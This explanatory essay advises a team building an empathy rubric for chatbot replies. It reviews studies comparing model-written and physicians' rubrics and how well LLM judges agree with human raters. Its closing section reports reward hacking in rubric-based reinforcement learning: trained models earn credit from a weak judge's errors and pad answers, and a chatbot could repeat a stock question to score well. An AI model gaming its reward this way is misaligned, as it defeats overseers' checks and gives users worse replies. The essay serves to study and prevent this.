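*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 300 health questions. A model judge scored one answer to each question with both rubrics. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 when Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics without examples, and 0.55 when it first saw physicians' rubrics for similar questions. Because only one answer per question was scored, these figures don't show whether the two rubrics would rank competing answers to the same question in the same order.

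Even with the examples, the model missed about 41% of the physicians' criteria, and about 42% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. Both figures depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. The examples also led to more repetition. For instance, the model might write one criterion that rewards recommending a hospital transfer and another that penalises not recommending one.

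One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric subtracted 10 points for recommending manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. The rubric the model wrote without examples was more general, and it attached −5 points to a criterion that begins "Avoids suggesting any home management", so a judge who applied it literally would penalise a safe answer. An expert reviewer would probably notice the wrong sign in seconds. Mistakes like this may partly explain why answers averaged −0.04 with the rubrics the model wrote without examples and 0.37 with the physicians'.

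A newer method narrows the gap. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft five rubrics and keep the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. They then add missing criteria and remove those that the weaker model's answers clearly meet more often than the stronger model's do. Scores from these rubrics agreed with scores from experts' rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's did, but they still call expert-written rubrics the gold standard.

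A stronger model doesn't necessarily write kinder replies, so the empathy team should replace the two models' answers with replies that its specialists scored high and low. It could also borrow another step from Tkachenko and colleagues, in which a model writes a reply that satisfies every criterion and a reviewer who hasn't seen the rubric looks for what is still missing. The team's reviewer could also look for other faults, and might then find the reply with five questions before any user does.

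### Dividing the work

Non-experts are most useful at the start, when there are thousands of replies to sort. Their ratings can show which replies are likely anchors for each level and which ones raters disagree about. Experts then review a much smaller set, confirm or change the scores, and explain their reasons.

If the specialists see only the replies the panel selects, they will never see the panel's confident mistakes. Suppose the three specialists can each spare another four hours, enough for 240 scores in total. All three could score the same 20 candidate anchors, using 60 of the scores. The other 180 replies could be scored by one specialist each: 30 disputed replies and 150 chosen at random from those on which the panel agreed. If 2% of the replies on which the panel agreed were subtly dismissive, the sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, compared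 with 70% for a sample of 60.

*Xpertbench* used models instead of non-experts to draft a rubric for each task from an expert's reference answer. Experts rewrote each draft, another expert reviewed it, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. For grading, the model judge saw one answer that experts had already scored, with their reason for each decision. This took so much expert time that only 245 of the 1,346 tasks received it. The empathy team has an easier job because one rubric can cover thousands of replies, while each *Xpertbench* task needed its own.

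### Model judges as graders and as rivals

A model judge could apply the finished rubric to every new reply. It could also supply the standard in place of the non-expert panel, but the evidence for using model judges as graders is stronger.

Akyürek and colleagues had models and experts decide whether answers to 101 legal and financial tasks met each grading criterion. Two models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (kappas of 0.603 and 0.605, compared with 0.589). Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse (0.535). But professionals had already decided what a good answer should contain, so the judges only had to check whether it was there.

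Agreement was lower when judges had to choose the better answer overall. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers to 25 prompts in their field. The dietitians agreed with model judges 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%. If each answer in a pair was equally likely to win, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.28. The model judges are now two years old, and a fair assessment would also need to consider how often two psychologists agree. On empathy, newer models have come much closer to experts than crowdworkers did.

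A team might try to avoid paying for human ratings by using several model judges and trusting them when they agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is safe. Three people and five model judges rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between individual raters.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
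|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Of the three, raters could check only task quality against definite requirements. On task quality, the judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. On the other two, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people.

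As with shared error in a human panel, the judges' agreement with each other doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose people agree on linguistic acceptability only because they share a standard. One person's ratings then correlate √0.36, or 0.60, with that standard, and one judge's correlate 0.21/0.60, or about 0.35. The standard accounts for only 0.35², or about 0.12, of the judges' 0.36 agreement with each other. The other two-thirds comes from something the judges share and people don't.

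By the formula for shared error, the average of an unlimited number of such judges would correlate only about 0.58 with the human standard, while the average of ten people would reach 0.92. People may share errors too, and the judges may be right on some answers. But if the team wants its scores to reflect human judgement, it would do better to add people than judges.

Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of these judges would match even one person on either of the two subjective qualities. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because they assume that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks faster than it usually does when ratings are averaged. By the calculation above, an unlimited panel would roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability and do slightly better on hallucinations.

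Using models from different companies may not help much. On a second set of questions, about health, the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. A human panel is easier to diversify, for example by adding helpline volunteers to a group of crowdworkers.

Training also had limited success on the health questions. Three models initially used about a third of the human range of scores. Fine-tuning on human scores widened this to slightly more than the full human range, but raised the models' correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13. Like converting a panel's scores to the expert scale, fine-tuning mostly changed the spread of the scores, not their order. One model reached 0.18 when its prompt also included examples that people had scored, but that is still very low. So the team should give its model judge the anchors, but must still check the judge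 against people.

### When the rubric becomes a training target

If the team later trains its chatbot to score well on the rubric, small gaps in the rubric will matter much more, because training rewards any reply that exploits them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubric-based rewards to train models on medical and scientific questions. When a weak judge awarded the points, the models increasingly earned points from its mistakes. On the medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

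About a third of the false credits went to answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The team's description of a 2 is open to the same error, since the reply must both invite the person to say more and refer to something particular. It would be safer to ask the judge about each requirement separately and calculate the score from the two judgments.

A stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes but couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers became more complete (by 1.07 points) but less concise (by 2.91) and less accurate (by 0.85). About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded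 including something, so longer answers had more chances to earn points. The judges without the rubric were also models and may have had their own biases.

The empathy team's chatbot could learn to end every reply by picking a detail and asking "What was that like for you?" Each reply would earn a 2, but users would soon tire of the question. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts. It also describes an existing technique, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. Neither method guarantees that the rubric includes everything that matters. During training, the team should therefore have people compare new and old replies without the rubric, and stop if rubric scores keep rising but people no longer prefer the new replies.
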